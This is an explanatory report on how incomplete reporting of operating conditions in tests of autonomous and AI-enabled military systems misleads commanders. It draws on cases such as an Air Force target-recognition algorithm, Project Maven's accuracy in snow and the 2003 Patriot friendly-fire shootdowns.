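# Incomplete reporting of operating conditions in tests of autonomous military systems: ethical risks and remedies

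## How military systems are tested and why the conditions matter

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out how a weapon or other military system behaves before they rely on it. Testing means collecting data on that behaviour, and evaluation means judging the data against stated criteria, such as a required hit rate. The evaluator is the person or body that makes this judgement and reports it to those who decide on the system's use. The practice was developed for aircraft, guns and missiles. It now also has to cover autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, and decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides.

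Commanders cannot try an autonomous system in every place they might send it, so they depend heavily on test reports. A report can mislead them even if every statement in it is true. Suppose evaluators test a drone's target recognition in clear summer weather and report high accuracy without mentioning the weather. A unit that takes the drone into snow then has an accuracy figure that looks like evidence but has no bearing on its situation. A report is incomplete, in this sense, if readers cannot tell from it which expected conditions nobody tested, or in which ones the system performed badly. A report that says nobody tested the drone in snow is complete despite that gap in the testing. Incomplete reports invite misplaced trust, which means relying on a system more than the evidence for the present conditions supports.

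### From the developer to the soldier

The company that builds a system tests it first. Government testers then run developmental tests while the system is still being developed, to find faults and check it against its specifications. In operational tests, typical users, rather than engineers, operate the system in realistic conditions to show whether it can perform its mission. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of the US Department of the Air Force, describes the traditional sequence for aircraft. A design that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes can enter service. The military service declares "initial operating capability" when an ordinary unit can use the system effectively, and full capability may follow several years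 later.

Systems with AI components go through extra steps before the operational test. Jane Pinelis of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office described these steps at a 2022 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023). Testers first run the model in a laboratory on data reserved for testing. They next connect it to existing military equipment, and then have a person work with it. Pinelis stressed the need to learn whether a model performs as well in a new environment as it did in the laboratory.

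After a test, US agencies must report the test conditions and limitations along with the results, under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For systems on the Pentagon's oversight list, the report goes to the head of the service, the programme manager and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees operational tests independently of the programmes that build the systems and makes its own analysis. A major programme may not go beyond low-rate production until DOT&E has sent its report to the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees of Congress. Some systems instead follow the "middle tier" pathway for rapid prototyping and fielding, which Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its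 own oversight*, reported is outside DOT&E's formal mandate.

A responsible authority uses the evidence to decide whether to field the system. If it is fielded, instructors train the units and soldiers operate it. DOT&E's *The Value of Rigorous Statistical and Analytical Techniques in Test & Evaluation* (2016) describes informing "warfighters" of a system's capabilities and limitations as a basic purpose of operational testing. Yet the instruction does not name the units that use the system among the recipients of the report. These units will mostly learn about the system's limits through training, manuals and orders that other people prepare.

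### Operating conditions and the tested envelope

Operating conditions are everything about the setting that can change a system's performance, including weather, terrain, the angle of the sensor, jamming, enemy deception, the presence of civilians and friendly forces, and the crew and its workload. The tested envelope is the set of operating conditions for which there is test evidence. It is nearly always smaller than the set of conditions that occur in war, because testing takes time and money.

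An older American weapon shows how much smaller. It was an Army missile that released thirteen submunitions over a column of tanks, and an expert panel examined it in the National Academies' *Use of Experimental Design in Operational Testing*. Each submunition detected moving vehicles by sound, steered towards them and homed in with an infrared seeker. Wind, rain, temperature and cloud could all affect how well the submunitions selected targets, and dust or smoke could blind the seeker. For the operational test, planned for 1998, the Army had eight missiles and 21 remotely controlled vehicles to represent a tank battalion of about 150. The eight shots varied the range, the tank formation, the time of day and the severity of the threat, among other things. The panel observed that the plan left out many potentially influential factors, and the Army intended to fill the gaps with simulation.

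With so few shots, testers have to choose which conditions to test, and the panel found that operational tests tend to concentrate on the environments most likely to occur in the field. This choice is defensible, but it yields direct evidence about the common case and little about the system under severe stress. The panel suggested that one reason testers may avoid extremes is fear that readers will mistake a poor result in a rare scenario for the system's typical performance. Reporting the results for each condition, along with how likely that condition is, would remove much of that fear.

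According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), how much testing is enough depends on urgency, the risks and the end user's requirements, among other factors. There is no formula for deciding the amount. The study also warns that the test processes used in seventy years of military flying do not carry over directly to AI.

### Why learned software makes the conditions matter more

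In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, and a tester can read them. In machine learning, developers show a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs, and the model's procedure develops through this training. A model that recognises objects in images may contain hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, which generally have no plain meaning for a tester to inspect. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), such models can be sensitive to small changes in input, and their output depends in complex ways on the training data. Both properties make it harder to generalise from particular tests.

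Engineers who have measured a gun's range at temperatures of 0 and 20 degrees can estimate its range at 10, because ballistics gives them a theory of how range varies with temperature. With more caution, they can also extrapolate beyond the temperatures they tested. Machine learning has no such underlying theory, as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* explains, and learned systems often react chaotically to small variations in input. A model that recognises a tank at noon and at dusk might fail at four in the afternoon, when a shadow falls across the hull. Testers therefore have less basis for assuming that learned software will work in conditions that fall between the ones they tested.

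Training data also limit the conditions in which a model is reliable. The National Academies consider it certain that fielded models will encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. They give the example of a model mislabeling a type of object that was missing from its training data, a grave error when the label informs a decision about a target. Laboratory tests can easily miss such failures. If the reserved test images come from the same places and seasons as the training images, they have the same gaps, and the model will score well on them.

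Learned software may still be much better than the alternatives in many conditions. But a good result in one condition is weaker evidence of how it will perform in another, so readers need to know exactly which conditions the testers covered.

### Three ways a condition goes missing

Sometimes nobody tested the condition. The panel that studied the Army missile noted that testers learn nothing about bad weather from tests on dry days, but they avoid rain because their instruments work poorly in it and they can lose much of the data. Cost and safety also limit what gets tested. DOT&E gives both as reasons for the small number of live shots in tests of ships' defences against cruise missiles. Analysts there had four live events to check the simulation that covered the remaining threats and conditions.

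In other cases the testers have the data, but the evaluator averages results across conditions or leaves the conditions out of the report. This was once normal practice in the United States. A National Research Council panel reviewed reports of operational tests for *Analyzing and Reporting Test Results* (1998) and found that the vast majority concentrated on average scores and on comparing them with a requirement. Analysis of individual scenarios was almost always informal. Analysts often told the panel that the samples were too small for anything else, and they sometimes had as little as two months to work through large amounts of data. In the panel's example, a system with an average hit rate of 0.80 may meet its requirement even though it scored 1.00 in three scenarios and 0.20 in the fourth. In a starker example from the earlier panel report, a hit rate of 60 percent could mean 60 percent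 in every environment, or a perfect score in some and zero in the rest.

Guidance on testing has improved since then. DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* includes a model test plan for a guided weapon that still compares the overall average miss distance with the requirement, but adds statistical analysis to show the weapon's capabilities and limitations. That analysis may not appear on the page that a busy decision-maker reads.

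Even when a report includes a test condition, the people who use the system may never learn of it. For example, an evaluator may record that a seeker fails in heavy dust, but the training course may give only a single accuracy figure. Secrecy can also keep this information from users, because test agencies must follow classification rules when they handle data and reports. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that 58 states have endorsed a political declaration on military AI, which calls for the personnel who use these systems, or approve their use, to be trained well enough to understand the systems' limits.

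The three failures need different remedies. If a condition was never tested, evaluators need to run a new test, or at least state the omission in the report. If the evaluator averaged a condition away, someone can usually recover it from existing data with little work. If a finding was never shared outside headquarters, only the distribution list and the manual need to be improved.

### The arithmetic of a missing condition

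Overall accuracy is a weighted average. For each condition, multiply the share of cases that fall in it by the accuracy in it, then add up the products:

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here A is the overall accuracy, each w is the share of cases in one condition (the shares add up to 1), and each a is the accuracy in that condition. An overall test score uses the shares from the test, which may differ from those in the field.

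A hypothetical system is right 95 percent of the time in clear conditions and 30 percent of the time in degraded ones, such as fog or smoke. The two rows below differ only in their mix of clear and degraded cases.

| Setting | Clear cases | Degraded cases | Calculation | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 95% | 5% | 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.30 | 91.75% |
| Field | 40% | 60% | 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.30 | 56% |

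The same software makes about 8 errors per 100 cases in the test and 44 in the field. Each additional ten percentage points of degraded cases lowers its accuracy by 6.5 points. If the requirement were 90 percent, the system would pass its test but fall below the requirement in the field once degraded cases exceeded about 7.7 percent of the total. Readers can calculate the accuracy for any mix of cases if they have separate figures for degraded and non-degraded cases, but not from the overall 91.75 percent alone.

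The shares are a forecast. According to the National Academies, Pentagon planners give more weight to combinations of conditions that they think are likely or militarily important. An enemy who discovers that smoke defeats the system will presumably use more of it, so smoke will be more common in the field than the planners forecast.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. If ten of the 200 test cases were degraded and the system got three of those ten right, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy in degraded conditions would run from about 7 to 65 percent. With clear-weather accuracy held at 95 percent, the field calculation would then give an overall accuracy between about 42 and 77 percent. This is why the National Research Council wanted a confidence interval beside every estimate, including those for individual scenarios.

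For an untested condition, one of the accuracies in the formula is simply unknown. It cannot be lower than 0 or higher than 100 percent, however, and that puts limits on the total. If u is the untested share of field cases and a is the accuracy everywhere else, then

(1 − u) × a ≤ A ≤ (1 − u) × a + u

If a system is 95 percent accurate in tested conditions but 30 percent of field cases fall outside them, its overall field accuracy could be as low as 66.5 percent (0.70 × 0.95), if it fails every untested case, or as high as 96.5 percent, if it gets them all right. The width of this range always equals the untested share, so ten thousand more trials in already tested conditions, such as clear weather, would not narrow it. Assuming 95 percent accuracy throughout gives an estimate close to the top of the range.

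The extremes are seldom plausible, and engineers may have good grounds for a tighter estimate, from simulation or from a related system. Those grounds also need evidence, which engineers can set out in an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. The formula assumes that "degraded" means the same thing on the test range and in the field, but real jamming may be far stronger than the jamming used in tests. It also counts all errors alike, although overlooking a tank is very different from mistaking a bus for one. Evaluators would do better to run the calculation separately for each type of error.

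### The ethical problem

Soldiers who work beside the system, friendly forces within its reach and civilians near its targets bear the physical risk, and a commander accepts that risk on their behalf. At the 2022 workshop, Jacob Martinez of the Air Force's 47th Cyberspace Test Squadron said that the end user ultimately assumes the risk and takes responsibility. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems, however, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester when a system acts physically without human control. On either view, the commander needs to know what the risk is. A commander who reads that a system is 91.75 percent accurate and sends it into fog expects about 8 errors in 100, but the people nearby are exposed to 44. The information that would have changed the decision was in the test data, was in a report that stopped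 at headquarters, or could have come from a test that nobody ran. In the last case, someone could at least have recorded that the test was not run. A commander might still be right to use the system if the alternatives were worse, but making that judgement requires knowing about the gap in the evidence. An incomplete report leaves the commander unable to make it and the people at risk unable to question it.

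## Target recognition that failed when the view or the weather changed

Software for recognising military objects in images had trouble with changed conditions long before developers turned to machine learning. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report by the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), describes older systems as sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. Their failures reinforced a belief that only human analysts could reliably interpret complex scenes. Learned models can do much better, but two American cases, from 2021 and 2024, show that they can have the same weakness. Because these cases are no longer recent, their figures are weak evidence of how good current models are.

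### One missile from the side, several from above

In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target-recognition algorithm. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the algorithm did well at first, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in a sensor's oblique view. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, viewed from almost directly overhead. Simpson put its accuracy on the new data at "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence was about 90 percent.

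A change of angle that hardly affects a person's ability to recognise an object can make it much harder for a model trained on images. A missile on its launcher has a distinctive outline from the side, but from above it may be little more than a narrow strip, which a lorry or a length of pipe could resemble. Simpson blamed the training data the Air Force had supplied. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that this kind of brittleness arises when the training data contain too many images from one vantage point and too few from other angles, distances or conditions.

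The obvious remedy is to collect more images, as developers of driverless cars do, but this is harder for armed forces. They may have many overhead images of a Chinese or Russian missile but very few from other angles, because they cannot get close enough to photograph it from all sides. Developers therefore increasingly generate artificial training images from real ones. These can fill in missing angles, but someone still has to test the model on real images from those angles to find out whether the artificial ones helped.

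Simpson's account does not establish that the angle caused the failure, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. To separate the effects, testers could have used the same sensor throughout and added two trials, one with a single missile seen from overhead and one with several missiles seen obliquely. The cause would matter to a commander, because flying the drone on a different path could avoid the problem if the overhead view was to blame, but would not help if the model could not cope with several missiles at once.

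Simpson also gave no number of test images, no exact accuracy for the original view and no rule for scoring an image in which the algorithm found only some of the missiles. If the 25 percent came from 5 correct answers out of 20, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 9 to 49 percent. With 500 out of 2,000, it would be about 23 to 27 percent. Even 49 percent is far below 90, so the contrast holds despite the missing details. But we can't tell how common such failures were in other Air Force models from one official's spoken account of one experiment. Air Force Times also overstated the result in March 2026 when it wrote that the algorithm scored 25 percent "in real conditions", because Simpson had described a test with data from a second sensor.

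### Why confidence stayed at 90 percent

Confidence is a number that the model calculates about its own answer. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and only someone who already knows what is in the images can measure it. A typical recognition model gives each possible label a raw score z and then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

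Here pᵢ is the share for label i, n is the number of labels and exp is the exponential function. The model outputs the label with the largest share, and that share is its confidence. For example, if "missile" scores 3.2 and "no missile" scores 1.0, the model outputs "missile" with a confidence of 90 percent. Simpson did not explain how the Air Force algorithm computed its confidence, but this formula is very common. It uses only the image and the numbers learned in training, so the confidence can be high even when there is no missile on the ground.

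Developers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right. They can check this on images whose contents they know and adjust the scores if necessary, but the check only covers images like the ones they used. Suppose a model has learned from oblique images that a long bright shape on bare ground usually means a missile. If an overhead image of a pipe contains a similar shape, the model may label it a missile with high confidence. The model must also divide 100 percent among the labels it has, even when the object is unlike anything in its training data. Confidence does sometimes drop on unfamiliar images, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will.

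Simpson's statement that the algorithm "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time" is ambiguous. It could mean that the algorithm's average confidence was 90 percent. In that case a user would have expected 10 errors in 100 answers, but there were about 75. It could also mean that the algorithm gave a confident answer in 90 percent of cases. Then at least 65 of every 100 answers were both confident and wrong, since only about 25 were right.

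Either way, the common safeguard of passing doubtful detections to a human and letting confident ones through would have failed. It saves work as long as confidence tracks accuracy, but in the overhead view most of the errors would have gone through unchecked. The testers discovered the problem because they knew the right answers, whereas a unit in the field usually has only the confidence score. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that performance outside the training data degrades unpredictably and without warning. It adds that autonomy is most useful where communications are cut, which is also where no human can step in. A test report that gives a model's confidence therefore also needs to give its measured accuracy for each condition.

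### Project Maven and the snow

Project Maven is a Pentagon initiative, founded in 2017, to bring AI to the armed forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the name covers two things, which press reports often confuse. Maven's recognition models find and label objects in satellite and drone imagery. Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, displays those detections on a map alongside other intelligence and helps operators choose a weapon for each target. The accuracy figures below are for the recognition models.

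According to Lawfare, special operators who received Maven's first software found it useless and disconnected it. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but Maven's detections were still wrong more than half the time.

In February 2024 Bloomberg published accuracy figures from the US military. *NYT* (York, 2024), an article for the Kyiv Independent, relayed that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, falling to 30 percent in snow. Other outlets repeated the figures in 2026, including Tech Brew in *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*, but the conditions they reported changed between accounts.

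| Account | Object | Soldiers | Maven | Maven in difficult conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| York, April 2024 | A tank | 84% | About 60% | 30% in snow |
| Air Force Times, March 2026 | Objects in general | 84% | About 60% | Below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility |
| Tech Brew, 2026 | Objects in general | About 84% | About 60% | No figure |

Someone who read only the Air Force Times version would suppose that the military had also measured Maven's performance in fog and rain, while someone who read only Tech Brew would have no reason to think about weather.

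Even the fullest version gives no figure for soldiers in snow, who presumably also do worse, so the size of Maven's disadvantage there is unknown. "Snow" could mean falling snow, which obscures the view, or lying snow, which changes the background and may cover the tank. It is also unclear whether the 60 percent figure includes the snowy images.

It matters whether the 60 percent includes snow, because if it does, we can solve the weighted-accuracy formula for Maven's accuracy on the remaining images.

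| Share of test images with snow | Accuracy without snow, if the average is 60% and accuracy in snow is 30% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 67.5% |
| 40% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% |

So the same average could describe a mediocre system or one that is very good on snow-free images and nearly useless on snowy ones, and a commander would want to use the two differently. If the 60 percent instead applies only to images without snow, Maven's overall accuracy would be 45 percent in a month when half the images were snowy and 30 percent in a month when all of them were.

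In both American cases, military testers found the weakness and officials made it public. Simpson sensibly concluded that the Air Force should keep working on target recognition with better data. But the published figures are too sparse to serve as a test report, because they don't show how Maven performed in dust or at night, or whether it was tested in those conditions.

### What counts as a correct identification

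People check Maven's detections, so the accuracy of the software alone is arguably the wrong thing to judge. Some evidence supports this objection. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in about October 2021 on a US test in which AI alone reached 44 percent precision and people alone reached about 85 percent. When the AI showed people where to look, they exceeded 95 percent and finished in about an hour, compared with more than five hours previously.

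How much human review helps in snow depends on the kind of error. Precision, in its technical sense, is the share of flagged objects that really are targets. A model with low precision may still flag nearly every target, along with many false alarms that analysts can discard. But analysts who check only the flagged objects will not find the targets the model missed. If Maven's 30 percent means that it found 30 of every 100 tanks in snow, those analysts could confirm at most 30. Soldiers working without Maven identified 84 in 100, though not necessarily in snow. If the 30 percent mostly reflects false alarms, human review would correct many of the errors. The published figures do not separate the two kinds of error.

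Software can also recognise an object correctly without identifying a lawful target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. Even if his account is right, Maven's detection would count as a success in a test of vehicle recognition. Test reports should therefore include what the software had to recognise, as well as the conditions.

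### Snow, camouflage and battle damage

A small civilian experiment measured the effect of falling snow more cleanly. *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) compared two models that search drone images for people in need of rescue. The researchers superimposed snowflakes on the images, and varied the participants' clothing, their position and the amount of snow on the ground. A basic convolutional neural network, a common type of image model, was right 73.1 percent of the time without snowflakes and 58.2 percent with them. The accuracy of a ResNet, a deeper network with shortcut connections between its layers, fell from 94.3 to 89.7 percent. The greatest height at which the researchers could detect a person fell from 27 to 24 metres.

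The better model's errors rose from about 6 to 10 in 100, while the basic model's rose from 27 to 42. The better model's increase was proportionally larger but far smaller in percentage points, so a collapse like Maven's is not inevitable. The comparison is limited because snowflakes pasted onto an image do not reproduce dim light or a wet lens, and military drones and satellites capture images from much greater heights.

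Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting on the front line in Ukraine captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate is not backed by a described test, but his company builds semi-autonomous drones and has little reason to understate what they can do. He thought automatic targeting worked well in large offensives against targets in the open.

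War also changes the objects that the software has to recognise. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, mentions that the algorithms struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Testers have to decide what counts as a correct answer for a wrecked tank, because the software may still classify it as a tank even though it is no longer worth attacking. The review adds that training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and that in 2021–22 the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Selecting models for one theatre makes sense, but their results there are weak evidence of how they would perform elsewhere.

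In principle, engineers could avoid some of this testing by predicting a model's accuracy in a new setting. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) concluded that the Pentagon needed analytical tools to do this and was not on course to develop them. Without such tools, a commander must rely mostly on measured results for each condition.

### Maven in 2026

Maven Smart System, which had the snow problem in 2024, has since become standard equipment. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg announced that it would become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, according to CSIS. The platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October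 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). That leaves users fewer separate tools to check it against.

Officials and analysts mostly describe Maven's performance in terms of speed and scale. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the system matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an official account of how the Army's V Corps uses Maven, also emphasises faster decisions. CSIS maintains that the system can speed up targeting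 without sacrificing analytical rigour, but it gives no accuracy figures, either overall or by condition. In 2026, Air Force Times and Tech Brew cited the accuracy figures from 2024.

Those figures are probably out of date. Developers have had two more winters of imagery to learn from, and CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since the 2023–24 exercises. But retraining can make a model worse in some conditions even when it improves the average. The National Academies therefore want testers to evaluate each retrained model under the earlier conditions as well as the new ones. They also found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, and that Maven's capabilities had been added to existing Air Force programmes after fielding, outside the usual acquisition process. Maven's new status may bring it closer to that process.

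Recognition tests would not catch every error in a system such as Maven. On the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, and members of Congress asked whether Maven had selected the school as a target. According to Air Force Times, sources briefed on preliminary findings said that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence, and former officials blamed old data that people had entered into Maven. The Pentagon had given no official explanation by late March. If those accounts are correct, the condition that mattered was the age of the data, which image-recognition tests do not measure.

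An enemy who knew how badly Maven performed in snow would move tanks when it snowed, which is a reasonable argument for keeping detailed results from the public but not from the people who use Maven. Maven Smart System runs on classified networks, so the Pentagon could show its analysts and commanders the accuracy for each condition without publishing anything.

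## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 and trust in automated air defence

Knowing where a system is weak matters even more when its software can fire on targets as well as identify them. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has a setting in which it engages a target unless the crew stop it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets and killed the three men aboard. Military exercises since 1988 had shown that batteries were liable to fire on friendly aircraft. Patriot classified targets using criteria written by programmers, so systems without machine learning can also fail in this way.

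### How Patriot classifies and engages

Patriot's radar follows each object in the sky as a "track", and the computer sorts the tracks into types such as aircraft, ballistic missile and anti-radiation missile. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions, so it threatens the battery itself. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown, explains that the computer recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers this coded radio query, but if the transponder is broken, the aircraft does not respond and looks more like an enemy.

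John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two modes that determine what the system does after classification. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. Patriot in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon under human supervision.

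Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works lower down, in crowded and ambiguous airspace. Early studies that Hawley took part in suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. But in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic.

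### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

A Patriot missile hit Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, as the aircraft descended towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. British official papers give the date as 22 March because it was still the previous evening in Greenwich time. Both crew members died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator.

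The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track, got no answer and fired in self-defence, which their rules of engagement allowed.

The British inquiry found several contributory factors. The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The investigators thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, although ground crew had checked the equipment before the flight. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still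 on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that the computer fired on its own.

Training also mattered. The Ministry of Defence states that Patriot crews were trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. If the crew that fired had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

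The British figure for how long the crew could have waited is about one minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting systems to the people who use them.) The crew might have had time to ask the neighbouring battery about the track in a minute, but not in ten seconds. The British figure is better supported because the investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing.

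According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. On the day of the American announcement, a minister told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Hansard, 2004). Someone who read only the American summary would repair the transponders and leave the broad missile criteria unchanged.

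### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

UPI (2003) reported that after the first shootdown, a British group captain assured his crews that there was no danger of another. A day or two later, a Patriot battery's radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot, who took it for an enemy system, fired a missile that hit the battery. Patriot computers around the theatre were also displaying ballistic missiles that did not exist, according to an Army report quoted in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*. The computers usually corrected these errors themselves.

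Hawley recounts in *Patriot Wars* that commanders responded by having batteries put their launchers on standby. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was supposed to allow a second look at a target before firing.

On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared, and the tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the director only meant to prepare, but either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired a missile that hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

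Accounts differ on what the operators saw. Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley instead attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. On his account, there was nothing where the track showed a missile, and the interceptor found the jet while searching for a target with its own seeker, which it uses in the last part of its flight. Testers could have found the fault Central Command describes by flying aircraft past the radar and counting wrong labels, but to find the one Hawley describes, they would have had to recreate the interference of the battlefield.

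Keeping launchers on standby was itself a new operating condition. Commanders introduced it at most eleven days before White's death, which left little time to test it or train crews in it. Under this arrangement, an order to prepare the launchers had the effect of an order to fire.

### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was assigned to defend, and the task force counted eight certain intercepts and one probable. The task force found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents: encrypted IFF performed very poorly, air defence systems shared too little information, and Patriot's largely automatic operation suited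 heavy missile attacks better than the war that took place. It cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

Its figures help explain the third shortfall. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile engaged. Suppose Patriot recognises every enemy missile and wrongly labels one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. The table applies these invented error rates to the war in Iraq and to a hypothetical heavy attack.

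| Setting | Enemy missiles | Friendly flights | False missile warnings | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy missile attack | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 41 | 18% |

It makes sense to trust the symbol on the screen in the first setting. In the second, about four in five warnings would be false, even though the software is equally accurate. For at least half the warnings to be real in Iraq, Patriot could mislabel no more than about one friendly flight in 4,600. This calculation counts each flight once, so it understates the problem if several batteries tracked the same aircraft. It also leaves out the fact that the computer soon corrected some warnings, which makes the problem less severe.

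In 2003, US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties. The rate per sortie was low, at one in 20,500, but the two shootdowns were among only eleven engagements by those units. Testers could hardly have measured so low a rate through ordinary flying, because they would need about 61,000 friendly flights to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one shootdown. They can learn much more by staging difficult cases, such as a dead transponder, an aircraft off its route or a battery cut off from headquarters. Exercises had already done some of this.

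### What the exercises had found

Several of the earlier results became public only after the shootdowns, when reporters asked about them. The military's Joint Forces Command confirmed two incidents to Boese for *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

| Date | Test or exercise | Result | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Green Flag, with IFF and radio jammed | Simulated fire on friendly jets that strayed into missile zones 50% of the time | UPI |
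| 1988 | Green Flag, with IFF restored | The same, 6% of the time | UPI |
| August 1993 | Test in airspace dense with aircraft and air defences | "Unacceptably high levels" of simulated friendly fire | UPI |
| March 2000 | Joint field evaluation | Friendly aircraft targeted on two occasions | Boese |
| April 2002 | Exercise | Simulated engagements of friendly forces | Boese |

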